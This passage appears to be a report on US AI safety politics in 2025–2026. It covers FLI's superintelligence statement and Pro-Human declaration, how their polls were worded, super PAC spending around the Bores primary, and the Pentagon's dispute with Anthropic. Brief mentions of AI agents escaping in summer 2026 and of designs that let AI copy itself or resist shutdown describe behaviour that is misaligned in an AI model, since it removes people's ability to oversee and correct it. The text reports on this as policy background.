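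It is harder to separate the effect of ties to the Biden administration from the influence of investors, because Sacks, who made accusations about those ties, was himself an investor. We can't tell from his words whether Anthropic's Biden hires offended him or gave him a useful argument against rules he already opposed. Cruz made similar accusations before the election, so Trump's advisers did not invent them. The administration grew more interested in reviewing models in 2026, which shows that investors did not always get their way.

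The party gap on data centres could support two explanations. Congress divided over this part of AI policy with little involvement from safety advocates, as the salience explanation predicts. But voters in both parties mostly oppose data centres near their homes. Republicans in Congress may have defended data centres because Trump and his allies in the industry did. The gap would then be a result of that alliance.

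The evidence best supports the limited claim that relying on one president made the order easy to revoke. Advocates could have known this because RAND's researchers had said so. Personal ties gave opponents names and grants to cite, but there is little sign that this changed many Republicans' minds. A statute with Republican sponsors would have been harder to undo, though nobody knows whether advocates could have gotten one passed in 2023.

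A floor vote on the FRONTIER Act or a successor would help show which of the remaining explanations is right. If Republicans supported the bill while the administration's investor allies lobbied against it, neither advocates' old ties to the Biden administration nor the memory of Biden's order could be much of an obstacle. If Republicans voted against a bill that members of their own party had helped write, bipartisan sponsorship would seem to offer less protection than Green-Lowe believed.

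## Coalition statements across left and right, October 2025 to March 2026

The FRONTIER Act drew bipartisan backing from members of Congress, while the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sought it from broadcasters, unions, churches and retired officials. FLI published a one-sentence demand to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025 and a much longer declaration of principles in March 2026. Both attracted people who disagree on most other issues. Advocates still argue about whether such agreement can produce a law.

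### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI released the first text on 22 October 2025, eight days after David Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold:

- scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and controllably;
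- the public strongly supports building it.

A preamble lists their concerns, from people losing their economic value to extinction. The demand covers only AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so companies could keep building less capable systems. FLI did not say how to measure scientific agreement or public support, or who would enforce the prohibition.

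Steve Bannon and the conservative radio host Glenn Beck signed the statement, along with Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, described the conservative names as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement while his staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* drew attention to Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who had been one of Trump's earliest supporters. (FLI funds Transformer's publisher.) Max Tegmark, FLI's president, wrote to the heads of the major American developers but did not expect them to sign.

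More than 800 public figures signed at first, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*. FLI let anyone add a name online, and the count passed 15,000 the same day. It had passed 50,000 by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The current total is unclear. The statement's website showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō, but FLI's list of open letters had shown 134,015 a month earlier. FLI does not appear to have explained the difference.

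FLI also released a national poll. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), reported that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported unregulated development. Transformer reported that the 64 per cent combined the 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, which is more than the statement demands, with the 34 per cent who would allow it after confirmation that it was safe.

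Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted from 100 the 5 per cent who chose the status quo. About a fifth of respondents apparently chose neither robust regulation nor the status quo, and his figure would count them as opponents of a race.

### The meeting in New Orleans

For its second text, FLI wanted organisations to agree on a whole programme. In January 2026 about 90 people, including union representatives, church leaders and conservative academics, met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. According to Nguyen's report for The Verge, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), they did not know who else FLI had invited until they entered the room. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and the list of attendees remains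 private. Nguyen placed the meeting in early January, but the declaration is dated 26 to 28 January.

Some of the text was drafted before the meeting. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend, but she talked with Tegmark over several months and helped write it. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, had been to an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. He was surprised by how quickly people in New Orleans agreed, for instance that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots. At least 94 per cent of those present approved each principle. But FLI had chosen the guests, so their agreement is weak evidence of what most unions, churches or conservatives think.

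FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, called this "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen companies dominate similar events through their size and money. FLI had invited people from the industry to its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis were among those who endorsed the 23 principles for AI research it produced. Anthony Aguirre, an FLI co-founder, told Nguyen that some of FLI's former colleagues now ran companies that were racing to beat their rivals with the American government's backing.

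The Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March. It has 33 principles under five themes, although Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34.

| Theme | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Prohibit superintelligence on the conditions set in 2025; require off-switches; forbid designs that let AI copy itself or resist shutdown |
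| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no government bailouts for AI companies |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Test chatbots for psychological harm before release; label AI-generated content |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; control over personal data |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Legal liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives |

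The declaration does not contain the word "extinction." FLI kept its demand about superintelligence but listed it alongside 32 others, many of them on subjects that unions, parents and churches already cared about.

The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America signed. So did safety groups such as Encode, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Verge first reported that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had also signed, then corrected this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

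Signatories to the declaration agree only with "the spirit" of its principles, not necessarily with each one. The Project Liberty Institute said when it signed that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work. Organisations added later include a travel website and a photography business, and several names appear twice on the list of organisations.

### How the second poll was worded

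FLI surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026 to test the principles. The main question asked respondents to choose between two visions of AI. In Statement A, AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and relationships are safe, privacy rights are strong, and companies answer for harm. In Statement B, progress moves fast without heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. FLI's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80 per cent chose A and 10 per cent chose B. Statement A was chosen by 89 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 73 per cent of Trump's.

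Paired statements like these can inflate agreement because each respondent has to choose a whole bundle of policies. Among 100 voters, 45 might mainly want protection for children, 20 might want companies to pay for the harm they cause, and 15 might want strict limits on how powerful AI becomes. All 80 would choose Statement A, though only 15 of them had asked for the limits. Someone who wanted strong protection for children and light rules for everything else would have no suitable option.

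The wording also makes Statement A much more attractive, because it lists benefits but leaves out costs such as slower medical research or a smaller lead over China. Statement B has few rules but lists no benefits in return, such as cures or higher wages. Voters in the Politico poll had split when asked whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind other countries.

FLI also asked about each principle individually, which avoids much of the bundling, but the questions still didn't mention trade-offs. Support was still high, with 83 per cent agreeing, for example, that powerful systems need an off-switch. On superintelligence, 69 per cent supported the conditional prohibition, 9 per cent opposed it and 22 per cent did neither. This was the lowest support for any individual principle in FLI's summary, although the prohibition is the closest to the safety movement's main concern.

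The survey's sample is a smaller problem than its wording. FLI reports a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points, while a simple random sample of 1,004 people would have a margin of about 3.1. The difference probably comes from weighting the answers to match the electorate. The survey is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 435 people, which is easily enough to establish that A beat B.

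### What changed after the 2023 pause letter

No major AI company heeded FLI's March 2023 pause letter, and Musk, its most prominent signatory, was quietly starting a competitor at the time. By 2025 Tegmark no longer expected companies to stop on their own. He told O'Brien that he wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 |
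|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | 33 principles, including the same prohibition |
| Signatories | Mainly researchers and technology leaders; more than 30,000 in all | Researchers, conservative broadcasters, former officials, clergy and celebrities | Unions, religious bodies, parents' groups and campaigners, as well as individuals |
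| Main audience | AI developers, then governments if developers refused | The public and governments | Voters and the politicians who need their support |

Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supported all three texts. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had declined to sign the 2023 pause letter. He had been glad it existed but later regretted that, because opponents used it for years to mock anyone who warned about future AI, as if they had all wanted an immediate pause. He signed the 2025 statement because he thought nobody should build superintelligence until the risk of it killing everyone was very low. He noted that, unlike the 2023 letter, it did not call for an immediate pause.

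### What the signatories had agreed to

Dean Ball, who had left the White House two months earlier, called the 2025 statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that people could sign it comfortably only because it did not describe how a prohibition would work. He thought stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global organisation with almost unchecked power, which few signatories would want. He also did not see how existing research could continue under a rule against building something until it was safe. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

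Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball thought restrictions on child labour were far easier to carry out. Scott Alexander defended vague statements as a first step, because people need to learn that others share their concern before they can plan together. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised that Ball objected most to the conditions. He had assumed that FLI included them as a concession to people like Ball.

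Alexander's argument is a good reason to publish a short statement, but the signatories' own comments suggest that they would not agree on the next step. Bengio wrote about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while Moore called creating such machines immoral and completely unnecessary. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Lawmakers would have to choose between these positions. Nate Soares of MIRI, which was campaigning for a worldwide halt, would have written a different text but signed this one to avoid quarrelling over small differences.

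### Whether a coalition can become a movement

Weingarten gave the clearest account of how the declaration was supposed to work. She said that her union could put only limited pressure on lawmakers over child safety if it acted alone, but that they would get nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some political opponents made the same demand. She saw the declaration as a mission statement that would keep these groups coordinated.

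Signing the declaration did not commit anyone to vote, donate or call a representative. As a 501(c)(3), FLI could not endorse candidates, so other organisations would have to turn the declaration into electoral pressure. Allen told the New Orleans meeting that nobody could engineer a "pro-human movement" with money or media, and that a text could at most inspire one.

Humans First, an advocacy group that signed the declaration, soon found it hard to unite left and right. It had grown out of a project at the Center for AI Safety. In March 2026 it brought together a few dozen people from both sides in a New York church hall. A month later it relaunched as a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, a Trump ally and former Tea Party activist. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the joint approach was a great idea in theory, but that the left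 and right "operate in completely different ways". Some Trump supporters suspected the new group was a front for effective altruists, because its parent project had received early money from Open Philanthropy. Kremer denied taking any money from Dustin Moskovitz.

That failure was in organising together, which is harder than signing a joint statement. Separate groups could still campaign for the same policy among their own supporters, which is close to what Anton Leicht had recommended when he argued against a single mass movement.

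Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* made a different criticism in April 2026. It argued that advocates had warned of extinction before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men. On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction from AI and posted in the public chat of the protest group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. The article suggested that such violence might have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a coalition. One attack can't establish that, and the article noted that decades of climate activism had not produced the same kind of violence.

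In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, which suggested that warning about it was a poor way to attract supporters. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to general audiences, wanted advocates to start with people worried about their children or a local data centre, and called these worries "side roads" to his main concern. Alex McCoy, who led Humans First's work with the left, argued that Congress would write AI laws for whichever groups organised, so safety advocates would lose out if they stayed away from ordinary politics.

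Leicht still feared that a popular movement would drop extinction risk in favour of causes with more supporters. He told Transformer that there was a "huge epistemic gap" between AI insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution. The declaration partly supports both sides. FLI attracted unions and churches by writing about children, work and faith, as Sherman and McCoy would have advised. But its central safety demand became one of 33 principles, and its allies could be satisfied with progress on the other 32.

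### Campaigns and bills that followed

FLI had already begun an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, on 9 February. *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that FLI planned to spend up to $8 million on the campaign, which started in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. On 9 March, five days after the declaration came out, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with FLI on training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm from AI companions. This work concerns families and chatbots, not superintelligence.

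Ekō sought a million signatures for the declaration and was still collecting them in November 2026. Its appeal, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), was much more partisan than the original. It attacks "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" who make themselves "even more filthy rich", language that might appeal more to Bernie Sanders's supporters than to Beck's. The Center for AI Safety tried to make signatures more useful to lobbyists. Its later pledge for a global slowdown, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, asks for a postcode so that each name can reach the signer's representative.

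The clearest trace of FLI's statements in Congress is in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), drafted in March, which quotes both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement among its findings. The bill would halt construction of large AI data centres until Congress required federal approval of AI products before release, shared the industry's gains with workers and protected communities from higher electricity bills. It also asks for union jobs and climate protection. Sanders used the statement to support a policy its signatories had not endorsed, though Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that he and Bannon both opposed data centres.

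Sanders and Representative Greg Casar came closer to the statement's demand in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on the 3rd and unveiled on the 23rd (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). FLI's influence on the bill is uncertain. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), they cited that summer's escapes by AI agents and the companies' safety promises, but not the 2025 statement.

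The bill is also much stricter than the text that Bannon, Rice and the others signed. It would ban superintelligence permanently, with no provision for lifting the ban on the basis of scientific agreement or public support. Individuals who broke it could spend up to 20 years in prison. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce it, and developers would have to pause advanced work until the agency had rules in place.

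Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also defines superintelligence more broadly than FLI's statement, which covered only systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially everything. The bill covers any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale in 2026 might meet that definition, so a signatory could support the statement and reasonably oppose the bill. Ball had predicted this kind of difficulty when he said that a worked-out prohibition would be less pleasant to sign.

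## Money for elections, August 2025 to October 2026

Until 2025, AI safety advocates mostly stayed out of elections. Tax law barred many of their organisations from supporting candidates, and their funders feared making the cause partisan. The advocates changed their minds after people in the AI industry created a very large fund to defeat lawmakers who regulated AI.

### Leading the Future

The industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with $100 million promised for industry-friendly candidates in both parties. Fortune (2025) reported that the PAC's position on regulation matched that of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. Nearly all its money came from four people. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had campaigned against SB 1047. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife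 Anna together gave another $25 million.

These gifts account for almost all of the $75.1 million that the main super PAC has reported. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) gives the group's own total as $125 million by the end of 2025, when the four donors had given only $50 million. The rest may have been pledges, or gifts to Build American AI, an affiliated 501(c)(4) that does not have to name its donors.

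Leading the Future funds two other super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It gave each of them $10 million in the second quarter of 2026 and had $31.5 million left, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Its organisers copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024, and share a strategist with it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving money to possible allies in both parties. After the 2024 election, Congress passed one of the cryptocurrency industry's main bills.

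The group wants a single national framework that would preempt state laws. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead it, denied that it opposed all state laws and said it had supported New York's RAISE Act. The group supported the act only after Governor Hochul had weakened it, and remained opposed to the assemblyman who had pushed for the stronger version.

That assemblyman was Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. On 17 November 2025 Leading the Future named him as its first target and accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" (Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025)). Bores (2026) recalled that the group first promised to spend "millions" against him and three weeks later said it would spend at least $10 million.

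Some donors on the other side say they got involved because of this threat. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, said he spent money to support Bores because of threats to "make examples" of candidates who wanted regulation. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, says Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Even if he is right, Anthropic had been lobbying for bills, and Leading the Future extended the dispute to elections.

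### Public First and its donors

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Stewart is a former Republican congressman from Utah. Their network consists of a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action and three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values supports Republicans. The third, also called Public First, collects money and passes it on but buys no advertisements itself.

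Public First has fought attempts to override state laws, but Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress adopted a "comprehensive federal approach". He and Vlasto therefore disagree mainly about what states should get in return for giving up their own laws.

Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026 (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). A quarter of this was a $20 million gift from Anthropic in February, and Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) states that Public First Action may use both gifts only for public education and policy work, and not to influence any candidate's election, so Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) isn't quite right to describe the first gift as money for candidates.

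The restriction matters less than it seems, because Public First Action can pay for its educational work with Anthropic's money and spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

Anthropic's staff also gave money that could be spent directly on campaigns. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave the Public First super PAC $1 million, and five employees gave it about $2.15 million in total. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) also lists donors who work elsewhere, including Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000, and a Google DeepMind employee who gave $250,000.

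### From a donor to an advertisement

American law requires super PACs, but not 501(c)(4) nonprofits, to name their donors. A donor can therefore pay for election advertising anonymously by giving to such a nonprofit first.

| Step | Example | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| A donor gives to the nonprofit | Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action | Nothing, unless the donor announces it |
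| The nonprofit gives to a super PAC | $15.4 million from Public First Action to Jobs and Democracy by September 2026 | The nonprofit's name, the amount and the date, but not the original donors |
| A donor gives directly to a super PAC | Amodei's $1 million to Public First | The donor's name and employer, the amount and the date |
| One super PAC gives to another | $2 million from Public First to Jobs and Democracy on 12 June 2026 | Both names, the amount and the date |
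| A super PAC buys advertisements | $15 million from Jobs and Democracy for Bores | The amount, the candidate, and whether the spending is for or against, usually within a day or two |

Four Anthropic employees gave Public First $2.15 million between 8 and 11 June, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The next day Public First sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was buying advertisements for Bores before the 23 June primary. Super PACs did not have to report their June donors until July, so primary voters could not have known who made these gifts.

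Anyone who reports independent spending must also certify, under penalty of perjury, that they did not plan it with a candidate. AFT Solidarity (2026), a political arm of the American Federation of Teachers, certified this in the form it filed for $300,000 of spending in June. The rule is hard to enforce. A watchdog group said Dream NYC, one of the super PACs supporting Bores, had close enough ties to his campaign to raise concerns about illegal coordination.

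Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* called it ironic that a group campaigning for transparency from AI companies hid its own donors. The article calculated that at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors other than Anthropic had already reached the super PACs, since Anthropic's gift could not go to them. By September, Jobs and Democracy had received almost three-quarters of its money from the nonprofit. Leading the Future's super PACs mostly name their donors, although that network also has a nonprofit with undisclosed donors.

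Cohen told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard", which is true in Washington. But it was risky for this movement because Ted Cruz and others had already accused safety advocates of hidden influence over Biden's AI policy, and anonymous election money made that accusation easier to repeat.

### The populist groups

Two other groups opposed the AI industry in the 2026 elections, for different reasons. Democratic operatives Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched Guardrails Alliance on 18 June with support from technology workers, unions and parents. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) put its size at $5 million. Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy led the second group, Tomorrow Together.

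| | Public First | Guardrails Alliance | Tomorrow Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Anthropic (for education only), AI company staff, and others it does not name | AI industry employees and teachers' unions | Democratic Party donors |
| Whom it spends on | Mostly supports candidates, in both parties | Mostly attacks candidates it links to the AI industry, four Republicans and one Democrat in the general election | Attacks Republicans |
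| What its advertisements are about | Usually subjects other than AI | Politicians' positions on AI | Republicans' record on AI |

Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, explains how the two groups' beliefs differ. Public First's donors think advanced AI itself could be catastrophic and want both parties to support binding rules for frontier developers. The populists think the main problem is who controls AI, and they want to embarrass any candidate who benefits from the industry's money. Thomas said people could still stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the technology sector (*A tech worker-backed PAC is bringing a $5M knife* (2026)). Republicans who worry about superintelligence would find it hard to join a campaign framed that way.

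Reports on election money often label all these groups "pro-safety". The populists support regulation, and Guardrails Alliance backed Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan who wanted to ban superintelligence. But the populists could achieve much of what they want through rules on jobs and data centres that do nothing about loss of control over AI.

### The Bores primary

New York's 12th district covers the middle of Manhattan and part of its north. It is so Democratic that the primary effectively decides who represents it. Jerry Nadler was retiring and wanted Micah Lasher to succeed him. Lasher was a state assemblyman who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centres. Bores's rivals also included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and the lawyer George Conway.

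Leading the Future spent first, but Bores's supporters soon overtook it.

| Date in 2026 | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | $1.95 million | $0.6 million |
| 4 June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
| Final total, as reported after the 23 June primary | about $8 million | about $19 million |

All the spending against him came from Think Big. Most of the money for him came from Jobs and Democracy. Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, also supported him, as did Dream NYC, whose donors included staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. AI company employees also gave directly to his campaign. By 4 June, Transformer had counted 56 donations from Anthropic employees, worth $186,000, and 21 from OpenAI employees, worth $57,500. The OpenAI employees gave even though their company's president was helping to pay for the attacks on him. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg,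 the former mayor, spent $10 million on Lasher (NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*). The race was the second most expensive House primary on record.

Leading the Future attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Bores said he had left because of the immigration work. The attack was odd because Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's donors, but it suited Democratic voters much better than a complaint about AI regulation would have. Advertisements for Bores claimed that "rightwing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat and that he was "standing up to Big Tech", according to a press report quoted on the link blog skybrian.

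The money from Bores's supporters then became an issue too. In a debate, Lasher pointed out that Bores complained about one AI company's spending but left out Anthropic's, and Schlossberg called Bores's proposed regulation "a dream come true" for technology companies (Fortune (2026)). Schlossberg also said the race was a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Bores answered that the race was about whether to "regulate the powerful", and that teachers and technology workers had also joined his side (Newsday (2026)).

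Lasher won with 39 per cent to Bores's 35, and Schlossberg came third with 11, according to City & State (2026). In his victory speech Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Neither side's money clearly decided the result. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Encode's Nathan Calvin said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks made him famous, but his supporters also spent $19 million, and nobody can separate the effects of the backlash and their advertisements. The early polls are little help because they disagree. In March, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that Public First's poll had Bores leading with 20 per cent, while Leading the Future's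 had him at 11 per cent and Lasher at 6.

Leading the Future's first target had lost, but the group did not celebrate. Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework. Prediction markets had favoured Lasher since at least March, and he had Nadler's support and Bloomberg's money, so he might have won anyway. The seat still went to a supporter of the RAISE Act.

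That made the primary a poor test of whether a politician can regulate AI and survive politically, although Bores presented it as one. Carson had said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way". If he was right, the $15 million that his Public First network spent on Bores could have changed AI policy only by giving Congress a more forceful advocate, or by showing other politicians that they would get help too.

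### Whether the spending protects lawmakers

The case for election spending rests on that second effect. If a super PAC visibly ends one lawmaker's career over an AI bill, other politicians may drop the subject without the super PAC having to spend money attacking them too. Advocates can weaken this threat by showing that they will defend the lawmakers it targets. Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone" when they back AI safeguards. Kovacevich, who comes from the technology industry, agreed that both networks were partly "sending a signal to other politicians".

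It is unclear what politicians learned from the Bores race. The New Republic reported fears that his defeat would make them more reluctant to regulate AI. But politicians may also have noticed that his defenders outspent his attackers by more than two to one, and that he lost by only four points. In Utah, Republican state lawmaker Doug Fiefia campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his race for the state Senate. The White House had earlier pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. If candidates like Fiefia can win anyway, opposing the industry is less dangerous than advocates feared, but lawmakers also need less protection.

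Public First's other results are weaker evidence because both networks mostly chose incumbents, who usually win. By early July, every candidate Public First had supported except Bores had won, and only one of Leading the Future's candidates had lost. Carson planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, but by October Citation Needed had counted only 14.

Sledge found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in primaries, and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. This explains Leading the Future's caution better than Public First's, since Public First was supposed to benefit from that unpopularity.

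### Objections to the spending

Vlasto accused Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" of trying to buy Bores a seat. Other critics suspect that Anthropic favours rules that would help its own business. Carson replied that his group had raised $30 million before Anthropic gave anything, and that it had donors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X. These would be good answers if true, but outsiders can't check them because Public First Action keeps its donor list private. Anthropic's second gift brought its share of the money raised to as much as 40 per cent, assuming nobody else gave much in July. Advocates who want strict limits on every frontier developer have further reasons to worry about relying on one of those developers for funding.

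Another criticism of the advertisements is that they largely avoided AI, which *Three questions that will define AI's political power* reported of both large networks (Curi (2026)). One AI-funded advertisement for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, praised her for "standing up to big pharma" (News Times (2026)). Carson responded that voters' worries about the cost of living can't be separated from technology policy, because they are really about whether the economy works for ordinary people or for technology billionaires (Political Bytes (2026)).

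A simpler defence of advertisements about other issues is that they probably win more votes. A survey by Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen faster than any other. The politicians whom the networks want to influence can see who paid for an advertisement, whatever it is about. But a candidate who wins by talking about drug prices has no mandate to regulate AI, and the advertisements do nothing to make AI more important to voters. In 2025 Leicht had identified the issue's low salience as one of the movement's main weaknesses. Public First Action's educational work, which Anthropic's restricted gifts pay for, is better suited to raising it.

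Election money could also tie AI safety to the Democrats again. Public First tried to prevent this by setting up a separate super PAC for each party. Transformer counted about $17.9 million in spending by the network to support Democrats, and by October Citation Needed had counted $6.5 million to support Republicans. The network spent $15 million of the Democratic total on Bores and less than $3 million on all other Democrats, under half of what it spent supporting Republicans. This was easy to miss because most of the news coverage was about the Bores race.

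A critic replying to Transformer's article on transparency also thought this balance was a mistake. The critic said Public First was helping Trump-aligned conservatives with no real commitment to AI safety defeat more moderate Republicans, and was alienating potential allies on the left by intervening in bitter primaries. Supporting both parties helps only if the candidates would vote for safety rules, and a general advertisement doesn't commit them to that. Most of the Republicans Public First had backed lost in November, so few of them will vote on such rules in Congress soon.

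## The White House reconsiders oversight in 2026

Before 2026 the Trump administration had shown little interest in reviewing AI models before companies released them. In June Trump signed an order that created a voluntary process for such reviews. In the months before, his officials had labelled Anthropic, the developer most closely associated with AI safety, a national security risk, and Trump had cancelled an earlier signing with a few hours' notice.

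### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the only AI company with clearance for confidential military work before its dispute with the Pentagon, according to the German broadcaster DW. The company would not let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused to accept those limits. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage American systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) describes this declaration as the legal basis for a plan to cut all government ties with the company.

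Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, which reached different results. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures. She wrote that the government could stop using Claude but seemed to be punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her calling the government's reasoning "Orwellian". On 8 April an appeals court in Washington let the label stand while it considered the case, though it expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm.

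In late August Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported her observation that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 3 September Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)). He may have been relying on the Washington case, where the judges had left the restrictions in force. By then the label mattered less in practice. MeriTalk reported that Michael had described the move away from Anthropic's technology as about two-thirds complete in June.

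This dispute between a supplier and a customer was over contract terms and had little to do with laws on catastrophic risk. It mattered to advocates because White House officials had spent the previous autumn attacking Anthropic and the safety movement together. In 2026, officials discussed a form of model review with Anthropic while the lawsuits continued, which suggests that the association was not enough to ruin every safety proposal.

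### Mythos and the order Trump postponed

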